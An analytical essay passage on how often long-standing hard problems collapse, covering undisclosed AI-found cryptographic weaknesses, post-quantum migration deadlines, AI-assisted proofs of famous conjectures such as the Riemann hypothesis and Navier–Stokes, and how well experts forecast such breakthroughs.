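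The two companies also confirmed that their researchers separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models "in recent months". They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so they are not programming mistakes that an update could fix. They added that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies say they promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

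Nobody has said publicly which standards are affected or how badly. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that the flaws could weaken some of the mathematical assumptions behind those standards or break the standards completely. It is also not public whether OpenAI and Anthropic found the same weakness. If they did, a third group might well find it too. The companies point out that American labs are not the only ones doing such research.

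The agencies ruled out a threat that is both immediate and widespread, which is a narrower claim than the companies' statement that there is no immediate threat to the public. Neither gave a number of bits. Johnson takes the companies' statement as a sign that their technology is not close to completely breaking any modern cryptography, which is plausible, but the companies did not say so directly.

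Outsiders have tried to work out which systems are affected. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian collected their views in Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, and warns that they may or may not draw on private information:

- Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed and that the matter was serious. Prince advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are affected.
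- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in NSA's guidance that the discovery may concern common 256-bit elliptic curves.
- Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was broken, and added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of NSA, said people were reading too much into the advisories, and called the matter a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

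The statements from Prince, Valsorda and Schneier point in a similar direction, but they are not independent confirmations. Prince's advice is a precaution, Valsorda's view is deduced from a public document, and Schneier's is second-hand. Still, advice from someone who has been briefed deserves more weight than general speculation online.

Later news was more about control over the research than about the weaknesses. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report from 6 December, says Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at NSA's request. One of Reuters' two unnamed sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for such work and a first look at any significant findings. According to Soghoian,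 neither the government nor the companies had named an affected algorithm as of 7 December.

### Hybrids, replaceable schemes and earlier deadlines

The official advice does not depend on knowing which systems are affected. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). CIRG also recommends continuing the transition despite the attack on structured lattices, because a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could break today's systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires.

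CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each of two schemes has an 18 percent chance of being broken within ten years, and they fail independently, the chance that both are broken is about 3 percent. The real chance is higher, because the same AI models can attack both schemes, and a sufficiently large quantum computer would break the half that isn't post-quantum. NIST's October transition report nevertheless confirmed a route for certifying products that use hybrid key exchange, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026).

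Another recommendation is cryptographic agility, which means building systems so that operators can replace one scheme quickly without redesigning everything around it. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that some equipment has its cryptography built in for its whole working life, so even a purchase with stronger protection could create a lasting weakness. NSA tells operators to list the public-key algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the guidance also asks operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of which are widely used to secure websites.

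CIRG wants NIST and other bodies to standardise more public-key schemes with diverse designs, even if some are less efficient. This would reduce the damage from a single mathematical discovery. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on structured lattices, so one good enough attack could affect both key exchange and signatures.

Several deadlines had already moved before December. An executive order in June moved the deadline for US federal systems from 2035 to 2030. NIST's October report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), set out a more detailed timetable. The table below combines dates from Otto, EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) and the companies' statement.

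| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New US national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI finish moving their own systems, with critical ones earlier |
| 2029 | Google's target, set in March 2026 |
| End of 2030 | NIST starts to discourage RSA and elliptic curves, and federal systems should have post-quantum key exchange |
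| 2031 | Federal systems should have post-quantum signatures |
| After 2035 | NIST no longer allows the old methods |

The later dates will probably change, because NIST said on 3 December that it would soon release a more aggressive timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. This is perhaps the clearest public sign of how seriously the people who know the details take the weaknesses. But it is ambiguous, since both companies are prominent targets and can afford a fast migration more easily than most organisations.

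Encrypted messages are more urgent than signatures because an adversary can record them now and decrypt them later, even if the cryptography has been replaced in the meantime. But Soghoian warns that a rushed migration could take important systems offline. Ryan advises people who already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, since a mistake made while hurriedly changing keys is a greater risk to them than the new lattice attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends urgent preparation but "a measured approach" for most users.

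### Counting a weakness of unknown size

Bernstein counts only published attacks, which would exclude the undisclosed weaknesses. Counting them as a complete break would go beyond what anyone has confirmed.

The estimated hazard rate depends on what the companies found, so the table gives a range. It is based on a hypothetical set of ten widely used schemes, each followed for 20 years (200 scheme-years in total), with no earlier breaks. The last column gives the highest yearly rate that would still leave at least a 5 percent chance of seeing so few breaks.

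| What the findings turn out to be | Breaks counted | Estimated yearly rate | Highest plausible yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small to count | 0 | 0 | 1.5% |
| One break | 1 | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Two unrelated breaks | 2 | 1% | 3.1% |

The secrecy therefore matters a lot for the central estimate, but the highest plausible rate only doubles.

Secrecy matters more for the size of the jump. If a scheme with 128 bits of security lost either 10 or 30 bits, the attack would still be beyond anyone's reach today. Either loss would fit the public statements, but an attack after the 30-bit loss would take about a million times less work than one after the 10-bit loss. The size should therefore be recorded as unknown but above zero, not as an average of earlier breaks. The date is also uncertain, since the only public clue is "recent months".

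Someone else may also have discovered the weaknesses earlier. Soghoian asks whether NSA already knew about them, which outsiders cannot determine. Cryptographers have kept such knowledge secret before. The IBM team that designed the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and kept it secret after discussions with NSA. Academic researchers did not publish the method until 1990.

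If the NSA does get a first look at future findings, secrecy will distort the base rate in a way that is hard to correct. A Kaplan–Meier estimate can account for schemes that drop out of public view, but only if dropping out is unrelated to how likely they are to break. Under a first-look rule, the schemes that drop out would tend to be the ones with serious weaknesses, so those left would look safer than schemes in general. The pause in research at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic has a similar effect. If few or no breaks are published in 2027, the remaining schemes might be strong, or the teams most able to break them might have stopped looking or been unable to publish.

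## Has AI changed the rate at which long-open problems fall?

AI models' mathematical results are mostly public, unlike the cryptographic weaknesses, so they are a better test of whether hard problems are now solved faster. Famous conjectures had a half-life of about a century, so each had roughly a 0.7 percent chance of being settled in any one year. Between May and December 2026, AI models settled at least five famous conjectures that had been open for more than 40 years.

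### From the Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Most of the early results were answers to questions that Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, had left open. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began cataloguing them on a website in 2023. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University asked ChatGPT about problem 339, and it pointed to a published solution that the catalogue had missed. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used it to find lost solutions to nine more, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

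AI then helped produce original proofs. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college before finishing, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers are divisible by others. Nobody could find an earlier proof, and Barreto checked the new one with Aristotle, an AI tool that certifies a proof's logic (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*). The table lists the larger, later results.

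| Date in 2026 | Problem | Years open | System and human role | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture (false) | 80 | Internal OpenAI model | Nine mathematicians |
| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture (false) | 87 | AI model used by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, after Akhil Mathew suggested the problem | Lean, within a day |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem | 26 as a prize problem | About 10,000 OpenAI agents, directed by mathematicians | Lean |
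| November | VP ≠ VNP (true) | 47 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Two separate proofs |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis (true) | 167 | Claude, with Alpöge guiding the search | Lean, endorsed by two outside groups |
| 2 December | One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | About 40 | Google DeepMind agents, guided by Carlo Pagano | Computer check of the main theorems |

OpenAI also announced ten results from its model Astra on 1 August, including solutions to three more Erdős problems. In December 2026, Radar Digital reported the proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts the statistics of class groups. Class groups measure how far a number system is from having only one way to factorise each number.

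The human role varied a lot. The mathematicians who coordinated OpenAI's agents on Navier–Stokes did not contribute as subject experts, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Alpöge proposed the initial strategy for the Riemann hypothesis and worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

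The Riemann hypothesis was proved in stages. It says that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line down the middle of a strip. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported a proof that no zero comes within some fixed distance of the strip's edges. The full proof followed a month later.

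Human experts had worked through the October proof, but nobody has yet explained the full proof, which is about 17 million lines of Lean code, in readable form. Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

### Two counterexamples

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that move each point by applying polynomials to its coordinates. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that such a map never sends two points to the same place if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The size of the determinant is the factor by which the map stretches area or volume near each point. With one variable, the determinant is the slope, and a polynomial with the same non-zero slope everywhere is a straight line, so it never takes the same value twice.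 With more variables, a determinant that is never zero ensures that neighbouring points land in different places, but distant points might still land together.

Non-polynomial maps can easily do this. One example sends (x, y) to the point at distance √2 × e^(x/2) from the origin and at angle y × e^(−x). Its determinant is 1 everywhere, but angles repeat after every full turn, so infinitely many points land in the same place. For 87 years nobody could find a polynomial map with the same defect or prove that none existed.

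Roytburg (2026) explains in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that the map Alpöge posted has a determinant of −2 everywhere and sends three different points to the same place. Anyone can confirm this by differentiating the polynomials and substituting the three points. Explaining why such a map exists is much harder. Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Roytburg that it would be nice "to be able to tell a story" about it.

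The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if we choose the unit carefully. In a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, for example, the unit can be the distance between two points 4 columns and 33 rows apart. The square of that distance is 4² + 33² = 1,105, which also equals 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24². Counting reflections, each point far from the edge has 32 others at this distance, and the grid has about 15 million such pairs. Larger grids allow more of these coincidences, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better.

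OpenAI's model found arrangements that do, using algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the whole numbers. The grid has a simple link to that subject. If i is the square root of −1, then a² + b² is (a + bi) times (a − bi), and 1,105 is a sum of two squares in so many ways because its prime factors 5, 13 and 17 each split into two factors in this larger system. But nobody had successfully applied the more advanced theory to unit distances. Mathematicians generally believed the conjecture, which may have discouraged them from looking for a counterexample. Within weeks of the model's result, mathematicians had substantially improved it, and four of them had used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

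### Proofs that finished human work

In other cases, an AI model supplied the last step of a research programme that people had developed. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had built singularities by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows. Their construction applied an outside force to the fluid, which the prize rules allow only if it is smooth. The force for each flow was smooth, but the combined force was not.

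OpenAI's agents found a sequence for which it was. The agents took 88 hours, and a different model took another 17 to write the proof in Lean, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Estimates of the computing cost range from several million dollars to at least $10 million.

A proof about percolation, the study of random networks, had an even clearer precursor. It concerns an infinite grid in which each link is present with the same probability. Above a critical probability, an infinite connected cluster is certain to appear. Mathematicians conjectured that no infinite cluster exists at exactly the critical probability, but they could not prove this for three to ten dimensions. In 2024 Gady Kozma and Shahaf Nitzan showed that the conjecture would follow from a fairly simple inequality. An Anthropic employee posted Claude's proof of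 the inequality on 28 August 2026, without an announcement. Ahmed Bou-Rabee of the University of Pennsylvania told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the 2024 paper was the big breakthrough.

Human mathematicians might have solved both of these problems within a few years. There was no comparable sign that the Jacobian conjecture was close to a solution, but a count of solved problems gives all three the same weight.

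### Testing the old rate on lists fixed in advance

The seven Millennium Prize Problems are a small but clean test because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000. If their half-life is 100 years, each had about a 16 percent chance of being solved by 2026, so the expected number of solutions is about 1.2.

| Problem | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | Proved by Grigori Perelman, 2002–2003 |
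| Navier–Stokes | Solved by OpenAI's agents, September 2026 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Proved by Alpöge and Claude, November 2026 |
| Yang–Mills existence and mass gap | Existence proved by an OpenAI model, October 2026; mass gap open |
| Hodge conjecture | Open |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Open |
| P versus NP | Open |

Yang–Mills theory underlies the standard description of subatomic particles. The prize requires a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero (the mass gap). DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's October result answered only half of this.

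The expert committee that checked the existence proof found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). Even when Lean has confirmed that a proof is valid, people still have to check that it proves the right statement.

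Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* reported in September that OpenAI was close to solving the Hodge conjecture, but no solution had appeared by early December. The Clay Mathematics Institute's count of solved problems lags behind the proofs. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and broad acceptance by mathematicians, so the Poincaré conjecture is still the only problem for which it has awarded a prize. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) defends the "unhurried nature" of this process.

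At the old rate, we expected 1.2 solutions and had about a 9 percent chance of seeing three or more, so the three solutions are not remarkable. Their timing is harder to explain. Six problems were open at the start of 2026, and the chance that two or more would be solved that year was about 1 in 1,400. The chance of this happening in any year since 2000 was still only about 2 percent.

Stephen Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems also suggests a faster rate. METR counted four as settled by the end of 2025, leaving 14. Two of those, the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, were settled in 2026. At the old rate, the chance of two or more being settled in one year is about 1 in 240. Navier–Stokes is also on the list, but Smale wrote the equations without an outside force, so OpenAI's solution may not settle that entry. Because the Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, we can't multiply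 the two lists' probabilities.

These lists are strong evidence that the old rate no longer held in 2026, but they are too short to measure the new one. Two of the 14 problems were solved in a year, or 14 percent. If the problems were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 43 percent.

### Lists drawn up afterwards

A list compiled after the event can make the change look far more certain than it is. At the old rate, any 20 famous problems would yield an average of 0.14 solutions a year, and the chance of three or more in one year would be about 1 in 2,500. Someone could easily list 20 famous problems today, include the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, VP versus VNP and the Riemann hypothesis, and conclude that the old rate must be wrong.

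But the calculation only works if someone chose the 20 problems before knowing which would be solved. Among the 206 open conjectures that Sempere took from Wikipedia in 2023, we would expect about 1.4 to be solved each year at the old rate, and three or more in about 17 percent of years. If someone picked three that were solved in such a year and added 17 that were still open, the calculation would give a probability of 1 in 2,500, even though the year was ordinary.

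ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) offers a larger list for future tests. Language models ranked the problems by importance, and the current edition, dated 6 October 2026, keeps resolved problems in their original places. At the old rate, three or four of the 500 would be resolved each year. A fair count would have to exclude the 17 entries whose solutions were already under review or in dispute.

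### Failures, old solutions and neglected problems

Companies have little reason to announce the problems their models couldn't solve. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Tao describes the record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Anthropic did report its failure on the Riemann hypothesis in August, but in a post about the progress Claude made along the way.

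A few projects have published both successes and failures. In 2025 Tao and three colleagues tried 67 problems with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection. It slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. This success rate is high partly because in many of the problems the goal was to find a better number or arrangement, so a small gain counted.

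Success was much rarer on questions that needed a full solution. A team led by Google DeepMind used its Gemini model to examine 700 open Erdős problems and reported in January 2026 that it had solved four and found old solutions to nine more. In May, another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The share newly solved rose from 0.6 to 2.5 percent, but the second team considered only problems already written in formal logic, which may have been easier for an AI system.

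Previously published solutions also inflate the count. According to a public record that Tao started, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems to solved status between October 2025 and February 2026. Most of this help was literature search. Scientific American reported at least two problems for which a model had produced an original proof with little human input. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto announced what seemed to be the first such proof, for problem 333, but within hours another user found that Erdős had published a solution in 1977.

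Solving 100 problems in about four months is a rate of about 25 a month, compared with between five and six a month over the previous 20 months. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the earlier figure also includes rediscovered proofs. Some of the increase also came from extra human effort, since Bloom had added a comment section in August 2025 that attracted many more people to the site.

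Many Erdős problems had also stayed open because few people worked on them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that, for the most part, solving one has no broader implications, and that a solution to an obscure one is rarely worth submitting to a journal. Solving a problem that three people had looked at in 40 years gives little evidence about how fast well-studied problems will be solved. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* noted in August that AI had not yet solved any problem in the two hardest categories of a list kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

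Neglect can't explain the later results, though, because mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem for generations. An AI model's failure on another problem doesn't make these proofs less surprising. Unreported failures mainly affect estimates of how likely a given attempt is to succeed. Estimating how many problems on a fixed list fall each year only requires knowing which ones fell.

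Records of failed attempts may improve. Left to Solve, a website that lists more than 57,000 open problems for AI agents to work on, publishes a "graveyard" of unsuccessful attempts and why they failed. But comparisons with unaided mathematicians are disappearing. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped trying because there is "no point anymore".

### Why collapses cluster

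The probabilities above assume that each problem is solved independently of the others. This was a reasonable approximation when a different specialist worked on each one. Wiles's progress on Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, had no effect on the Poincaré conjecture. But an AI model can work on every problem at once, so when a more capable model arrives, all the problems that were slightly too hard for earlier models become solvable in the same month.

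Suppose the same 20 famous problems fall only when a much better solver appears. Each year there is a 2.8 percent chance of such a solver, and when one appears, each problem has a 25 percent chance of falling. The average is still 0.14 solutions a year, but three or more problems now fall together about once in 40 years instead of once in 2,500. A cluster like that of 2026 would then be far less surprising.

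Shared methods also cause solutions to cluster. According to DoNews, OpenAI's October release included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves spread out, and this proof also settled the Kakeya and restriction conjectures. Counting these as three collapses would overstate the amount of independent evidence.

Competition between companies also affects when results appear. OpenAI says it was inspired to work on Navier–Stokes by rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a Millennium problem. The pair had instead solved related problems about fluids without friction. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their method and adopted it, which OpenAI denied. Whoever is right, the two announcements came 12 hours apart because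 each group was reacting to the other.

When proofs are published in batches, their publication dates cluster regardless of when they were found. On 6 October OpenAI released a repository of manuscripts on well-known problems. The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians had not asked for the work, and that an advisory group had told AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. If companies followed that advice, results might arrive in fewer but larger batches, as each public model reached problems that earlier models had never tried.

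Ten results from one model are closer to one observation than to ten when estimating how often bursts of solutions occur. The 2026 rate is also not a reliable forecast for later years, because it depends on how soon better models arrive. When OpenAI introduced Astra on 1 August, the model could not solve any of the six open Millennium problems. A newer OpenAI model solved one of them less than six weeks later.

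## Did experts see the collapses coming?

Before many of these collapses, specialists could name a missing step or a weak point but could rarely say when it would matter. The best evidence of this is what they said at the time, because people who recall their expectations later already know the outcome.

### Statements before and after

In June 2021, less than 14 months before SIKE was broken, Craig Costello of Microsoft Research defended it in a talk for NIST. *The Case for SIKE* (Costello, 2021) marked ten years of the underlying method with ten points in SIKE's favour, beginning with "A decade unscathed". The slides included a disclaimer about Costello's "strong partisan bias" and a remark by Daniel Apon of NIST that SIKE was fantastic but slow, and that the problem behind it was relatively new.

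Costello offered $55,000 in prizes for breaking two deliberately small versions of SIKE, which its team believed had well under 64 bits of security. Such prizes can give early warning when attacks improve gradually, because attackers should break the small versions first. They gave no warning here because the July 2022 attack worked on both small and large versions.

Specialists looking back at the same decade of research disagreed about whether there had been a warning that SIKE would be broken. Its co-inventor David Jao called the attack "really unexpected", according to Packet Storm's *Post Quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out By Single Core PC*. Dustin Moody, one of the leaders of NIST's competition, told Quanta Magazine that it "came out of the blue". Chris Peikert said, in remarks that StatNano (2022) reprinted, that serious attacks usually come soon after a scheme appears, build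 up over time or only weaken it, and that the attack on SIKE fit none of these patterns. But an expert quoted in The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC* said the extra information that SIKE publishes had always been "a potential weakness", and listed several attacks that had exploited it.

Many researchers expected a much faster matrix multiplication algorithm than anyone had, because they believed the exponent was 2. They were right that the record could fall a long way, but the exponent is above 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues' "extreme confidence" that the exponent was 2, which Aaronson doubted only because nobody had a strong argument for it. The proof that it is higher surprised Aaronson more than the exponent's value did, because such a proof had seemed almost as hard as proving P ≠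 NP.

Experts did better on some other questions. Andris Ambainis and Aaronson conjectured in 2009 that a certain kind of quantum speed-up is impossible, and an AI proof confirmed it in November 2026 (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). But being right about the answer does not help much in predicting when a proof will come. The evening before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, a dinner companion asked Aaronson whether it was still several years away, and Aaronson said not to be sure of such things any more (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

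William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has given a rare account of repeated forecasts for one problem, the unique games conjecture. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is computationally infeasible to get even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls predicting in 2006 that it would be proved by 2011, and in 2016 that it would be proved by 2026. In January 2026, Gasarch thought a proof would take another 10 to 20 years. OpenAI released one that October, among 372 results described in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), so the 2016 forecast was more accurate than the one made nine months before the proof.

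### Three polls on P versus NP

Gasarch also polled researchers about P versus NP in 2001, 2011 and 2018. *The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch 2002) reports the first results, and Gasarch's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* compares all three polls. The table's fifth column counts only respondents who gave a view about the date, including "never".

| Poll published | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Expected an answer before 2100 | Named the 2020s |
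|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 62 of 79 (78%) | 13 |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 81 of 144 (56%) | 17 |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 84 of 124 (68%) | 26 |

Among respondents who picked a side, the share who believed P ≠ NP was 87 percent in 2002, 91 percent in 2012 and 88 percent in 2019, so opinion hardly moved. The share of all respondents rose from 61 to 88 percent, but 22 people had no opinion in the first poll, and the online form for the third pushed people towards a yes or no.

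The dates varied far more. In the first poll, 17 people wrongly expected an answer before 2020. Juris Hartmanis, one of the founders of the field, named 2012. In the third poll, Gasarch separated people known to have thought seriously about the problem from everyone else. These specialists were more likely than the others to choose P ≠ NP (99 percent, against 87 percent) but less likely to expect a solution before 2100 (55 percent, against 69 percent).

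Lance Fortnow answered 2050 in the first poll, adding that the solution might come in 5 years or 500. In the third, Fortnow joked about always answering "50 years in the future". Always giving that answer fits a constant chance of about 2 percent a year that the problem will be solved, which means the expected wait stays at about 50 years for as long as it remains unsolved.

The polls also contain two hints of later collapses. In 2011, 14 of the 21 people who commented on graph isomorphism thought it had a polynomial algorithm, and two guessed a quasi-polynomial running time of n^(O(log n)). László Babai announced a quasi-polynomial algorithm four years later. In 2018 Paul Beame thought it plausible that the strong exponential time hypothesis was false, and suggested that Gasarch include both it and the exponential time hypothesis in his next poll. The strong version is a stronger assumption,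 so doubting it was not the same as predicting the 2026 refutation.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Complexity theorists and number theorists know the literature on their problems, but the collapses of 2026 depended largely on how fast AI models improved, which few forecasters predicted correctly. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. FrontierMath, in the first row, is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems with known answers.

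| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
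| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still predicted slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

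The largest error concerned mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate was about 2054, which was 28 years too late. In August 2025 or later, Todd gave such a result only a 7 percent chance by December 2027, partly because Todd believed that problems with known answers would be much easier for AI than problems needing new ideas.

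These misses are correlated, because when models improve faster than expected, nearly every such forecast turns out too low. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026. AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress, by contrast overestimated how fast AI would improve. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75 percent.

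### Is a proof about P versus NP near?

Aaronson and Fortnow now disagree about how soon the largest remaining problem in their field, P versus NP, will be solved. On 25 November 2026 Aaronson wrote that he felt, for the first time, "that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". On 3 December, in Computational Complexity, Fortnow repeated his long-held expectation that he would not live to see a proof "by man or machine".

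Both believe that P ≠ NP. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis lowered Aaronson's confidence in this from 97 to 95 percent, and the proof that VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96. The recent results have, however, greatly changed his view of how soon someone might prove that P ≠ NP.

Aaronson bases his case on November's lower bounds. AI models had just proved two that experts had thought far out of reach, and P ≠ NP would be a lower bound too. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with diagonalisation, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson thinks this lets them avoid one well-known obstacle to such proofs, but he cannot yet explain how they avoid another.

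Fortnow argues that nobody has a good approach to proving P ≠ NP because we do not understand computation well enough. Fortnow compares using language models on the problem to asking many cavemen to reach the moon. Neural networks are one kind of efficient algorithm, so a proof would have to show that no choice of weights lets a neural network find large groups of mutual friends in every social network. We can't yet explain why existing neural networks work as well as they do.

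A reader named Patrick objected that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, in which case Fortnow would need to be confident that people could not solve the problem in centuries. Patrick also pointed to the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. Proving it meant showing that no possible arrangement was denser, which must once have looked hopeless, but mathematicians eventually proved it.

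The objection weakens the argument based on how many algorithms a proof must rule out, but it doesn't provide an approach to proving P ≠ NP. Also, VP ≠ VNP concerns only circuits that add and multiply, while P ≠ NP concerns every efficient algorithm. Still, an expert's sense that no approach exists is weaker evidence than it was a year ago, because Aaronson had felt much the same about the matrix multiplication bound.

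The disagreement is partly about how likely a solution is in any given year. At the old rate of about 0.7 percent a year, the chance of a solution within ten years is about 7 percent. At 14 percent a year, the share of Smale's open problems solved in 2026, it is 78 percent. One year of data is too little to tell which rate is closer to the truth. A proof next year would refute Fortnow at once, but a long wait would count against Aaronson only gradually, because "not far" has no date.

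### The cases together

The table below combines the main collapses in mathematics, algorithms and cryptography, with each warning graded by the same rule. A warning is clear if, at least a month before the collapse, someone had published a large advance on the same problem or shown that one specific further step would be enough. It is weak if the evidence was only about a related problem or variant, or was expert opinion or good results in practice. "None found" means only that no such evidence turned up.

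The year counts for conjectures and schemes start at first publication. The counts for algorithms are rougher and start at either the beginning of a serious search or the last large improvement.

| Case | Years believed hard | Prior warning | Size of jump | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 357 | Clear: link to another conjecture, 1986 | Exponents up to 4 million → all | None |
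| Poincaré conjecture | 99 | Clear: Hamilton's programme, 1982 | Special cases → all | None |
| Bounded prime gaps | 164 | Clear: conditional proof, 2005 | No bound → 70 million | None |
| Cap sets | 29 | Weak: related case, days earlier | About 3^n/n → 2.756^n | None |
| Sensitivity conjecture | 27 | Clear: reduction, 1992 | Exponential bound → fourth power | None |
| Unit distances | 80 | None found | Believed true → false | None |
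| Jacobian conjecture | 87 | Weak: variant refuted, 1994 | Open → false | None |
| Navier–Stokes | 26 | Clear: singularity with a non-smooth force | Non-smooth force → smooth | None |
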